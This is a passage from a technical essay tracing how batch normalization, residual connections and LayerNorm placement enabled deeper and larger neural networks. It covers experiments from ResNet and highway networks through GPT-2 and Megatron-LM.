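De and Smith disagreed with Santurkar and colleagues about which benefit of batch normalization matters most. With small batches, the best learning rate for De and Smith's residual networks was about the same with and without normalization, yet the normalized networks were still more accurate. The higher learning rates that a smoother loss surface allows therefore could not explain the gain. They concluded that the main benefit is making deeper networks trainable, because batch normalization shrinks each block's contribution relative to the residual connection around it. Santurkar and colleagues could not have seen this effect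 because they had left out residual networks, which seemed to bring similar benefits of their own, and this partly explains the disagreement.

Researchers adopted batch normalization quickly despite uncertainty about why it works. According to IEEE's *Batch normalization*, it became one of the most widely used components in deep learning within a year of publication and is still standard in convolutional networks. In July 2025, Ioffe and Szegedy received the Test of Time Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

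### ImageNet in an hour

Engineers can shorten training by splitting each batch among many processors. Keeping every processor busy requires a larger batch, which means fewer steps for the same number of passes through the data. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook worked out how to use larger batches without losing accuracy. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network with batch normalization and about 25 million parameters.

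Compare $k$ steps on small batches of $n$ images with one step on all $kn$ images. The small steps move the weights by

$$-\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j<k}\sum_{x \in B_j}\nabla l(x, w_{t+j})$$

and the single large step moves them by

$$-\hat{\eta}\,\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{j<k}\sum_{x \in B_j}\nabla l(x, w_t)$$

If the gradient hardly changes over $k$ small steps with learning rate $\eta$, a single step on a batch $k$ times larger gives nearly the same update when its learning rate is $\hat{\eta} = k\eta$. A batch 32 times larger therefore needs a learning rate 32 times higher.

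Increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size fails early in training, when the network changes quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore raised the rate gradually over the first five passes through the data, a procedure called warmup. ResNet-50 had an error of 23.60% with batches of 256 images. With batches of 8,192, the error was 23.74% with warmup and 24.84% without it. It was 41.67% when the learning rate stayed at its small-batch value. Even with warmup, the error rose to 24.79% with batches of about 16,000 images, and training diverged beyond about 65,000.

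Training time fell from 29 hours on 8 graphics processors (GPUs) to one hour on 256, but total processor time rose slightly, from 232 to 256 GPU-hours. Five months later, Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, reported training ResNet-50 in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, also 256 GPU-hours. Their model reached 74.9% accuracy, slightly below the 76.3% of Goyal and colleagues.

Every network in the Facebook experiments used batch normalization, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed. De and Smith later compared it with alternatives on a 50-layer network. With batches of 256, batch normalization gave 75.0% accuracy and SkipInit, their one-line substitute, gave 74.9%. With batches of 4,096, batch normalization still gave 74.9%, but SkipInit fell to 70.8% and Fixup, an initialization scheme from 2019, fell to 73.0%. Batch normalization therefore contributed a good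 deal to fast training with large batches on many processors.

Goyal and colleagues wrote that faster training could give researchers results sooner and let companies train on "billions of images per day" from the internet. The second use would mean training on more data, although the main experiment kept the network and the training set the same size.

### Where it breaks

Batch normalization makes the network's output for one image depend on the other images in the batch. If the last value in the batch of four above changes from 17 to 37, the mean rises to 15 and the standard deviation to about 13. The third value is still 11, but its normalized value falls from 0.2 to about −0.3. With a gain of 1 and no shift, a ReLU would now output zero for that example, although the example itself has not changed.

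Some of this noise is useful. De and Smith found that test accuracy peaked when the layer computed its statistics over about 64 images, even though larger batches gave a lower training loss. With very small batches, the estimates become poor. With a single example, a unit that produces one number has a mean equal to that number, so the layer outputs $\beta$ whatever the input. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) criticizes the method on these grounds and adds that batch statistics can misrepresent the full data, especially early in training, which matters because the test-time averages come from them. A convolutional layer can still average over positions in a single image, but the result differs from what it computes with a full batch.

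Batch normalization's dependence on the other images in a batch also complicates training on many machines. Goyal and colleagues point out that changing the number of images normalized together changes the loss function. They therefore had each processor normalize its own 32 images separately, regardless of the total batch size.

Batch normalization is also difficult to apply to text. Ioffe and Szegedy left recurrent networks, then the usual choice for language, to future work. A recurrent network would need separate statistics for each position in a sentence, because its activations change as it processes the words. Sentences differ in length, so in a batch of 32 perhaps only three reach the hundredth word, and three values give a poor estimate of a mean. A test sentence longer than any in the training data would have no stored statistics for its last words.

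Pooling all the positions, as convolutional networks do, includes later tokens in the mean, which leaks information about the token to be predicted during training. That information is missing when the model generates text. These difficulties probably explain much of why language models did not adopt batch normalization. Their designers could instead use LayerNorm, which normalizes across the activations for a single token and needs no batch.

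### Spikes that arrive late

Batch normalization can also make training unstable. If a layer's weights become $a$ times larger, its normalized output stays the same and the gradient becomes $a$ times smaller. Each update is then $a$ times smaller while the weights are $a$ times larger, so the direction of the weights changes $a^2$ times more slowly. How fast the layer learns therefore depends on $\eta/\|w\|^2$, often called the effective learning rate. Ioffe and Szegedy saw this as a safeguard, since it slows the growth of large weights. But the effective rate can rise during training even when the nominal rate stays fixed.

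Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*, worked out what can happen next in linear regression. Let $r$ be the tangent of the angle between the current weights $w$ and the best direction $\hat{w}$. Each training step changes it according to

$$r_{t+1} = \frac{|\hat{\eta}_t - 1|}{1 + \hat{\eta}_t r_t^2}\, r_t, \qquad \hat{\eta}_t = \frac{\eta\,\alpha_t\,\rho_t}{\|w_t\|^2}$$

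where $\alpha$ is the learned gain and $\rho$ is the length of the part of $\hat{w}$ that points along $w$. When the angle is small, each step multiplies the error by about $|\hat{\eta}_t - 1|$. An effective rate of 1.5 halves the error, while a rate of 2.5 makes it grow by half.

As the weights turn towards the best direction, $\rho$ rises and so does the gain. The length of the weights barely changes, so the effective rate also rises. If it passes a threshold slightly above 2, the weights start to swing away and the loss jumps after a long stable period. The swing lowers $\rho$ and the gain and lengthens the weights, which reduces the effective rate. Gao and colleagues proved that the swing ends after a finite number of steps and that the angle never exceeds 45 degrees. The better aligned the weights are beforehand, the longer the spike can be delayed. A low enough learning rate prevents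 it.

The proof requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and gradients computed on the whole training set, and the illustration used ten synthetic examples. Gao and colleagues therefore present it as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains the spikes in large models. Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) report related evidence from neural networks in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*. They combined batch normalization with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step and so raises the effective rate. Training became unstable at regular intervals, but it recovered each time and began a new period instead of diverging.

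### Faster training before larger networks

Ioffe and Szegedy's version of Inception was up to nine layers deeper than the original and had 25% more parameters. It still trained without batch normalization at its baseline learning rate, and failed only when they raised that rate fivefold. Their experiment therefore shows that batch normalization made faster training possible, but gives no example of a larger network that needed it. De and Smith provide better evidence on size, having found that 100-layer residual networks did not train without batch normalization or a substitute.

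In December 2015, ten months after Ioffe and Szegedy's paper, Kaiming He's group at Microsoft published the first residual networks, which were much deeper than earlier networks and used batch normalization throughout. The short gap makes it plausible that batch normalization led to larger networks, but residual connections also contributed. For networks of around 20 layers, careful initialization and a lower learning rate were already a workable substitute for batch normalization in 2015, though training was slower. Residual networks of a hundred layers or more had no such simple substitute until Fixup in 2019.

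## Residual connections

Batch normalization keeps the signals in a deep network at a workable size, but by late 2015 researchers had found that this was not enough to make extra layers useful. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, with batch normalization after every convolution. The 34-layer network made more mistakes on new images than the 18-layer network, and its training error was higher throughout training.

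Gradient descent failed to find a 34-layer network as good as the 18-layer one, even though such a network must exist. If you added 16 layers that copy their input to their output to the trained 18-layer network, you would get a 34-layer network that gives exactly the same answers. The deeper network therefore had enough capacity. Overfitting can't explain the result either, because an overfitted network does well on its training images, and the 34-layer network did worse on them than the 18-layer one.

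Kaiming He and colleagues also checked for vanishing gradients, but the gradients had healthy sizes, as expected with batch normalization. Training for three times as long did not help. They called the problem degradation and guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but left the cause to later research.

### Learning a correction

The copying argument suggests that ordinary layers find it hard to learn to pass their input through unchanged. A residual connection makes this the default. If the ideal output of a few layers is $H(x)$, those layers learn only the difference $F(x) = H(x) - x$, and the network adds the input back:

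$$y = x + F(x)$$

In each block of the original residual network, or ResNet, $F$ consists of two or three convolutional layers, and a shortcut carries $x$ around them. To copy its input, the block only needs weights close to zero in $F$. Adding $x$ to the output of $F$ requires no extra weights and almost no computation, so ResNet's designers could compare plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of parameters. The figures are error rates for the network's first guess on ImageNet validation images.

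| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts sped up early training in an 18-layer network but hardly changed its final error. They lowered the final error of a 34-layer network by 3.5 percentage points, and the reduction was far greater in deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10. A plain 110-layer network had an error above 60%, while the best of five residual networks of that depth reached 6.43%.

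For their deepest ImageNet models, He and colleagues used a three-layer block that requires less computation. The first layer reduces the number of channels (the separate feature maps a layer produces), the second applies its filters to this smaller set, and the third restores the original number. The next table compares these networks with VGG-16, a 2014 design.

| Network | Layers | Billions of multiply-adds per image | Top-five error |
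|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 | 15.3 | 9.33% |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 3.6 | 7.46% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.8 | 6.71% |
| ResNet-101 | 101 | 7.6 | 6.05% |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 11.3 | 5.71% |

The first gain from residual connections was greater depth with less computation. The 152-layer residual network had eight times as many layers as VGG's 19-layer version but needed 58% of the computation. An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-five error of 3.57%, compared with 4.82% for Ioffe and Szegedy's batch-normalized networks.

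The 34-layer network needed less computation than VGG because its layers had fewer filters. The plain version, without shortcuts, also needed only 3.6 billion multiply-adds, but its top-five error was 10.02%, worse than VGG-16's. Residual connections made the deep, narrow design accurate enough to be worth using.

### Highway networks came first

Seven months before ResNet, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had already used shortcuts to train networks of 100 layers. Each of their layers computes

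$$y = T(x)\,H(x) + (1 - T(x))\,x$$

where $H$ is an ordinary layer and $T$ is a gate with its own learned weights. When the gate is at 0, the layer copies its input, and when it is at 1, the layer behaves like a plain one. The gates start mostly closed, so a new network passes its input through almost unchanged. The idea came from the gates in Long Short-Term Memory.

A fuller account, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), compares plain and highway networks on handwritten digits. The team tried 100 random combinations of settings for each type of network at each depth. Plain networks trained well with 10 or 20 layers but much worse with 50 or 100. The 100-layer highway network reached a training loss more than 100 times lower than that of the plain network of the same size. In pilot experiments, training highway networks did not stall even with more than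 1,000 layers.

Srivastava and colleagues tested how much each layer contributed in trained 50-layer networks by forcing one layer at a time to copy its input. On digit recognition, bypassing any one of about 60% of the layers made almost no difference to the result. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, bypassing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably harmed performance.

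The highway experiments did not show that great depth improves accuracy on new images. The most accurate highway network on CIFAR-10 had 19 layers, and a 32-layer network with about half as many parameters did slightly worse. Kaiming He's ResNet team, which described highway networks as concurrent work, pointed out that nobody had shown an accuracy gain from highway networks of more than 100 layers. Srivastava's team deserves the credit for making networks that deep trainable, and the ResNet team for showing that the added layers could improve results.

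### The path that no layer multiplies

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out why a shortcut with no gate helps. Suppose every block computes $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$. Substituting each block's output into the next gives, for any later block $n$,

$$x_n = x_\ell + \sum_{i=\ell}^{n-1} F_i(x_i)$$

Each signal is an earlier signal plus a sum of corrections, whereas a plain network multiplies its input by one layer after another. Applying the chain rule to the loss $L$ gives

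$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_\ell} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_\ell}\sum_{i=\ell}^{n-1} F_i(x_i)\right)$$

The 1 in the brackets carries the gradient from block $n$ to block $\ell$ without multiplying it by any layer's weights, so the gradient survives even when the weights in the blocks are very small. The gradient could vanish only if the second term were −1 for every example in a batch, which is unlikely.

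Suppose a network has one number per layer and each $F$ has a slope of 0.1. A plain network of 100 such layers would multiply the gradient by $0.1^{100}$, which is effectively zero. With residual connections, the factor per block is $1 + 0.1 = 1.1$, so the gradient grows at every block. Residual connections therefore protect against vanishing gradients but can still allow exploding ones.

The derivation also predicts that any change to the shortcut will do harm. If each block multiplies the shortcut by 0.5, the 1 in the brackets becomes $0.5^{54}$ over 54 blocks, about one in 18 quadrillion. He and colleagues tested several such changes on CIFAR-10, using a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, and reported the median of five runs for each.

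| Treatment of the shortcut | Test error |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.61% |
| Halved | above 20% |
| Halved, with $F$ halved too | 12.35% |
| Gated as in a highway network, best starting value | 8.70% |
| Passed through a small convolution | 12.22% |
| Half its values randomly set to zero in training | above 20% |

Networks with a gate on only the shortcut, or with a convolution there, could in principle learn to leave the signal unchanged, so they could represent everything the ordinary ResNet could. Their training errors were still higher, which suggests a problem with optimization rather than capacity.

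### A thousand layers

The first ResNets partly obstructed the shortcut by applying a ReLU after each addition, which set negative values to zero. A 1,202-layer network of this kind, tested in 2015, had a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the difference to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images.

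"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks", the 2016 follow-up to the original ResNet paper, moved ReLU and batch normalization ahead of the convolutions inside the residual branch. With 1,001 layers, the test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.61% to 4.92%. With 164 layers, where the old ReLU placement did less harm, it fell from 5.93% to 5.46%. The new 1,001-layer network was slightly more accurate than the new 164-layer one but had six times as many parameters. Transformer designers later made a similar change when they adopted pre-norm, which normalizes the input of each sublayer.

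Greater depth also brought a small gain on ImageNet when the networks used the new blocks. The 200-layer network had an error of 20.7%, compared with 21.1% for the 152-layer one. With the original blocks, the 200-layer network had a higher error than the 152-layer one (21.8% compared with 21.3%), although its training error was lower. Computation grows in proportion to depth, and the 200-layer network took about three weeks to train on eight GPUs.

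### Short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, doubted that ResNets were really as deep as they looked. If three blocks have slopes $a$, $b$ and $c$, the gradient through them is

$$(1+a)(1+b)(1+c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc$$

Each of the eight terms is a path that passes through some of the blocks and skips the others. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and most of them pass through about half the blocks.

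Veit's team deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet. The error hardly changed unless the block was one of the few that shrink the image, and then it rose modestly. Deleting any layer of a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. The team also measured the gradient along individual paths and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues concluded that the gradient in residual networks travels through many short paths rather than being preserved through the whole depth.

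"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" tested whether training needs long paths by training a new network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks at each step, which gave an average path of 11.5 blocks. The network's error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Long paths were evidently unnecessary during training. The experiment doesn't show that a network with only 23 blocks would do as well, because every block was still trained over the course of the run.

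*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tests more directly whether parallel branches can replace depth. Its 14-layer network had ten parallel branches in each block and the same 1.7 million parameters as a 110-layer ResNet. The network's error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% for the original ResNet and 6.37% for the version with the clear shortcut. With only eight layers, the error rose to 7.37%. On this small task, at least, parallel branches could replace most of the depth.

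### Why batch normalization matters here

De and Smith explained why deep ResNets also need normalization. If the starting weights follow the $2/n$ rule, each branch's output has the same variance as its input, so adding the branch to the shortcut doubles the variance at every block. After 50 blocks, the variance has grown by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

With batch normalization in the branch, the branch's output has a variance of about 1, however large its input is. The variance of the running sum therefore rises by about 1 per block and reaches about $\ell$ at block $\ell$. The normalization layer divides the signal entering the branch by $\sqrt{\ell}$ to bring its variance back to 1. The branch supplies a fraction $1/(\ell+1)$ of the variance of the block's output, which is half at the first block but 1% at the 99th. In a network with $d$ blocks, normalization shrinks a typical branch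 by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, so most blocks begin close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

De and Smith's experiments separate the effect of shrinking the residual branches from that of preventing the variance from exploding. Dividing each block's output by $\sqrt{2}$ stops the variance from growing but leaves the branch as strong as the shortcut. With this change, a 100-layer network reached 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the 94.7% with batch normalization, and a 1,000-layer network did not train at all. Multiplying each branch by $1/\sqrt{d}$ at initialization instead gave 94.2% at both depths. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because these networks had no normalization and copied only its shrinking of the branches. De and Smith also cite earlier research which found that shortcuts alone only about double the depth at which a network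 can train. ResNet-152 therefore needed both residual connections and batch normalization, or something with the same effect.

This account fits well with Veit's, because a path through many weak branches carries very little gradient, so short paths dominate. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) also linked the many-paths behaviour to batch normalization, through the learned gain that multiplies its output.

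The original puzzle was different, because the plain 34-layer network had batch normalization and gradients of a healthy size. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) offers a possible explanation. The team found that gradients in plain ReLU networks look more like white noise as depth increases, even if they neither vanish nor explode. Even a gradient of the right size is little use for training if its direction is almost random. Residual connections greatly reduced this effect, but the team considered exactly how it influences training an open question.

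### From Go to transformers

DeepMind used residual blocks in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared a network of 20 residual blocks with the plain 12-layer convolutional network used in an earlier AlphaGo. The residual network raised the program's strength by more than 600 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 97% of games. Merging the network that chose moves with the one that predicted the winner added about 600 more.

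The comparison changed depth as well as the shortcuts, since 20 blocks contain about 40 layers, so it can't show how a plain 40-layer network would have played. But developers had used residual connections to build a deeper network within two years, and the system became much more capable.

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 with residual connections around every sublayer. The first version had only six blocks in each of its two halves, so it made little use of the depth that these shortcuts allowed. Later language models kept the connections as they grew deeper, and some researchers have since widened the single residual stream into several parallel ones, a design called hyper-connections. In 2020, De and Smith wrote that almost all state-of-the-art networks contained both shortcuts and normalization. Because adoption is so wide, large transformers without residual connections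 are hard to find for comparison. The popularity of these connections is therefore weaker evidence that networks need them than the image experiments are.

### Ten years later, in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Researchers long used shallow networks for this, typically with two to five layers for tasks such as controlling a simulated robot. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used residual connections, LayerNorm and a smooth alternative to ReLU to train networks with up to 1,024 layers.

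Their agents learned to reach goals without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward. A critic network learned to recognize which future states belonged to the same attempt as a given state and action, and an actor network learned to choose actions that the critic rated as likely to lead to the goal. On ten simulated tasks, the team measured how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal. Going from 4 to 64 layers raised this from 13 to 649 for a humanoid figure, and from 215 to 387 in the maze task with the smallest relative gain. Humanoids controlled by 4-layer networks fell or threw themselves towards the target, while those controlled by 16-layer networks walked. In one maze, an agent with a 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall in its way.

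Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, but training time rose from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024. Even with residual connections and normalization, the loss of a 1,024-layer actor exploded at the start of training, so Wang and colleagues kept the actor at 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic.

The long delay suggests that residual connections were not the main thing missing. Other researchers had already used them in reinforcement learning, but mostly to widen four-layer networks. Wang and colleagues tried deeper networks in several standard algorithms and found that performance stayed the same or got worse beyond four layers. Their own method also did much worse with 64 layers than with 4 in two of three tests on fixed, previously collected data. In another experiment, a deep network trained on experience collected by a shallow one did about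 as badly as a shallow learner. Depth became useful only with a suitable algorithm and plenty of fresh experience, which fast simulators on GPUs could supply.

### What the extra depth bought

The evidence that larger networks failed without residual connections is much stronger than the comparable evidence for initialization rules or batch normalization alone. At 110 layers, the plain and residual networks were the same size and both used batch normalization, but only the residual one trained well. The 2016 experiments confirmed this with repeated runs. Xiao and colleagues later trained much deeper plain networks, but only with special starting weights.

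The paper that introduced residual connections also presented a 152-layer ImageNet model, and He and colleagues followed it with networks of 200 and 1,001 layers about three months later. This was a clear increase in scale measured by layers, but the 152-layer model used less computation than VGG. Developers could also use residual connections to reduce computation. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than VGG-16 with a quarter of the computation. The features that ResNets learned were useful for other tasks too. Replacing VGG-16 with ResNet-101 in an object detector raised its score on a standard test from 21.2 to 27.2.

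Highway networks predated ResNet and were the closest substitute. In the 110-layer comparison, their gates gave an error of 8.70%, compared with 6.61% for ResNet, although ResNet's own developers ran the test. Engineers could also have built wider networks, as the same group had done earlier in 2015. Without ResNet, researchers would probably still have reached 100 layers at around the same time, but their networks would have been more complicated and gained less accuracy from the added depth.

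## Where layer normalization sits in a transformer

Deep residual networks need normalization as well as shortcuts, and batch normalization is poorly suited to text. The transformer's designers therefore gave every sublayer both a residual connection and a LayerNorm operation. From 2018, developers began moving LayerNorm from after the residual addition to before it. In at least one case, this small change stabilized a model that had failed to train properly at a larger size.

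### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Batch normalization compares one unit's values across a batch of examples. LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016), compares the values of all the units in a layer for a single example. For $H$ activations $a_1, \dots, a_H$, it computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_i (a_i - \mu)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(a)_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

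where training adjusts the gain $g_i$ and the shift $b_i$. A transformer does this separately for each token. If a token's activations are 3, 9, 11 and 17, LayerNorm turns them into −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 (with a gain of 1 and no shift). Batch normalization gives the same numbers when those four values come from four different examples. Because LayerNorm ignores other examples, it avoids batch normalization's problems with text and small batches.

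Ba and colleagues mainly wanted to shorten training, and most of their tests used recurrent networks. They also pointed out that batch normalization doesn't suit extremely large models spread over many machines, where batches have to be small.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. Their version, RMSNorm, only rescales:

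$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(a)_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_j a_j^2}}$$

The root mean square of 3, 9, 11 and 17 is about 11.2, so RMSNorm gives 0.27, 0.80, 0.98 and 1.52. Unlike LayerNorm's outputs, these values don't average zero, but doubling all the inputs still leaves them unchanged. In a recurrent translation model, LayerNorm raised the time for 1,000 training steps from 399 to 665 seconds. With RMSNorm, the same steps took 501 seconds, and the translations were of about the same quality. Across several kinds of model, RMSNorm cut running time by 7% to 64% compared with LayerNorm.

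Raschka notes in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper* that Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, used RMSNorm, but this doesn't show that Gopher needed RMSNorm to train. The measured advantage of RMSNorm over LayerNorm is speed, which a developer can use to train a larger model or to finish training sooner.

LayerNorm matters much more during training than afterwards. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removed every LayerNorm operation from trained GPT-2 models by training them a little further, and the largest model's loss rose by only 0.03. LayerNorm stabilizes training, but it also ties a model's components together and makes them harder to study separately, which was the reason for removing it.

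### Before or after the addition

The original transformer of 2017 normalizes after each residual addition, an arrangement known as post-norm:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)\big)$$

Pre-norm normalizes only the input of each sublayer and leaves the shortcut alone:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell)\big)$$

A pre-norm model also has one final LayerNorm before it makes its prediction, because nothing else normalizes the residual stream.

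The two placements treat the gradient differently. In a post-norm model, each sublayer multiplies it by

$$\frac{\partial x_{\ell+1}}{\partial x_\ell} = J_\ell\left(I + \frac{\partial F_\ell}{\partial x_\ell}\right)$$

where $J_\ell$ is the derivative of LayerNorm and $I$ is the contribution of the shortcut. In a pre-norm model, no such factor multiplies the shortcut. $J_\ell$ divides the gradient by roughly the standard deviation of LayerNorm's input. If the stream and the branch each have a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2, so each sublayer shrinks the gradient on the direct path by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 sublayers, and its direct path carries only 1/4,096 of the gradient. Paths through the branches also carry gradient, so the total need not vanish. But post-norm gives up the clear shortcut that worked best in Kaiming He's image networks.

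### Why post-norm needs warmup

Post-norm transformers usually need warmup, a gradual rise in the learning rate, over the first few thousand training steps. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-norm model to translate German into English and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The model reached about 34 with 4,000 steps of warmup and 8.45 without any. With 500 steps, it reached 31.16 at one learning rate but only 2.77 at twice that rate.

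Xiong and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the gradients at initialization. They analysed a simplified transformer with $d$ activations per token. In a post-norm model, the vector entering the last LayerNorm has an average squared length of $1.5d$, however many blocks there are. In a pre-norm model every block adds to the stream, so after $\ell$ blocks the squared length lies between $(1 + \ell/2)d$ and $(1 + 3\ell/2)d$. LayerNorm divides the gradient by the size of its input, so the larger stream gives smaller gradients. For a model of $L$ blocks, Xiong and colleagues derived these upper bounds on the gradient of the last feedforward weights:

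$$\text{post-norm: } O\big(d\sqrt{\ln d}\big), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } O\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}\right)$$

With 48 blocks, a typical activation entering the final LayerNorm has a size of about 1.2 in the post-norm model and between 5 and 8.5 in the pre-norm one, which makes the pre-norm gradient roughly four to seven times smaller. In real models, the post-norm gradient at the last sublayer stayed around 1.6 as depth increased, while the pre-norm gradient fell. Within a single post-norm model, gradients grew from the first block to the last, so a high learning rate at the start of training could change the last blocks' weights far too much. After warmup these gradients were small, and the model could be trained at the full learning rate.

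The pre-norm translation model reached about 34 BLEU without warmup. After 9 passes through the data, it did as well as the post-norm model did after 15. Xiong and colleagues also trained BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. They report that the pre-norm version reached the same loss 40% faster, in 500,000 steps instead of 700,000 (their text assigns these figures to the wrong models, apparently by mistake). The pre-norm BERT used three times the post-norm version's learning rate, and the post-norm version diverged at that higher rate.

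Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, agreed that pre-norm was more robust but doubted that unbalanced gradients were the root cause of unstable training. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. They found vanishing gradients only in post-norm decoders. Combining an 18-layer post-norm encoder with a pre-norm decoder removed the vanishing gradients, but training still diverged. They also noted that the Adam optimizer largely evens out differences in gradient size by adjusting the step size for each weight.

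Xiong and colleagues were worried about gradients that are too large near the output, so the encoder experiment doesn't refute them. The point about Adam is a better objection, although they found that plain gradient descent needed warmup too.

Liu and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on how far a model's output moves when its weights change slightly. In their analysis, the movement is proportional to

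$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i^2$$

where $N$ is the number of sublayers and $\beta_i^2$ is the share of the stream's variance that the $i$-th sublayer has just added. In a pre-norm model, the stream after $i$ sublayers holds $i$ contributions of similar size, so the share is $1/i$ and the sum grows like $\log N$. In a post-norm model, every LayerNorm shrinks what came before, so the newest contribution always has the same share and the sum grows like $N$. If that share is one half, a model with 96 sublayers has a sum of 48 with post-norm and about 5 with pre-norm.

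Experiments with random changes to the weights matched these formulas almost exactly. Changes taken from real Adam updates matched less closely, but the post-norm output still changed far more than the pre-norm output.

### GPT-2

By early 2019, several translation systems and research models already used pre-norm. OpenAI adopted it for GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues described that year in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They moved LayerNorm to the input of each sublayer, which they likened to the reordered residual blocks of 2016, and added another LayerNorm after the last block.

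To offset the growth of the residual stream with depth, GPT-2's developers also multiplied the initial weights of the residual layers by $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of those layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 blocks with two residual additions each, so $N$ is 96 and the factor is about 0.1. If each branch would otherwise add a variance of 1, each now adds 1/96, so together they add 1 instead of 96. De and Smith later found that the same scaling let image networks train without normalization.

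OpenAI trained four models. The smallest had 12 blocks and 117 million parameters, the same size as the original GPT, and the largest had 48 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, rose from 46% for the smallest to 63% for the largest. *Better language models and their implications* presented the results on 14 February 2019, but OpenAI released only a much smaller model because of concerns about malicious use.

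GPT-2 was more than ten times as large as its predecessor, and Radford and colleagues changed the architecture to allow for greater depth. But they do not report any training run that failed without those changes. They also collected a new training set of about 8 million web documents, doubled the length of text the model could process at once and used larger batches.

In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 48 blocks using both placements, trying a range of learning rates for each. Pre-norm with GPT-2's initialization reached a perplexity of 20.2. Perplexity is a transformation of the loss, and lower is better. Plain post-norm reached 24.8, and its best learning rate was a tenth as high. A post-norm model as deep as GPT-2 can therefore train, at least with modern methods, but it does considerably worse. Pre-norm probably gave OpenAI a better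 model and an easier run, without being strictly necessary at that depth.

### Megatron-LM and the larger BERT

The case for BERT is stronger, because attempts to enlarge it had already run into a limit. Another group had tried a version with 1.3 billion parameters and found that it did worse than BERT-large, which had 336 million. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia examined whether the order of operations was the cause.

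"Megatron-LM" (2019) reported results for BERT models of 336 and 752 million parameters. The original post-norm design worked well at the smaller size but was unstable at the larger one. When the researchers moved LayerNorm to the input of each sublayer, leaving no normalization on the shortcut, the 752-million-parameter model trained stably and reached a lower loss. They believed they were the first to report that this change made larger BERT models trainable.

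The same paper also describes larger models that use the new arrangement. RACE is a reading-comprehension test based on school exams, and SQuAD 2.0 is a set of questions about short passages, some of them unanswerable from the passage.

| Parameters | Blocks | GPUs | Perplexity on held-out text | RACE accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 million | 24 | 128 | 1.58 | 83.0% | 88.1 |
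| 1.3 billion | 24 | 256 | 1.30 | 87.3% | 90.2 |
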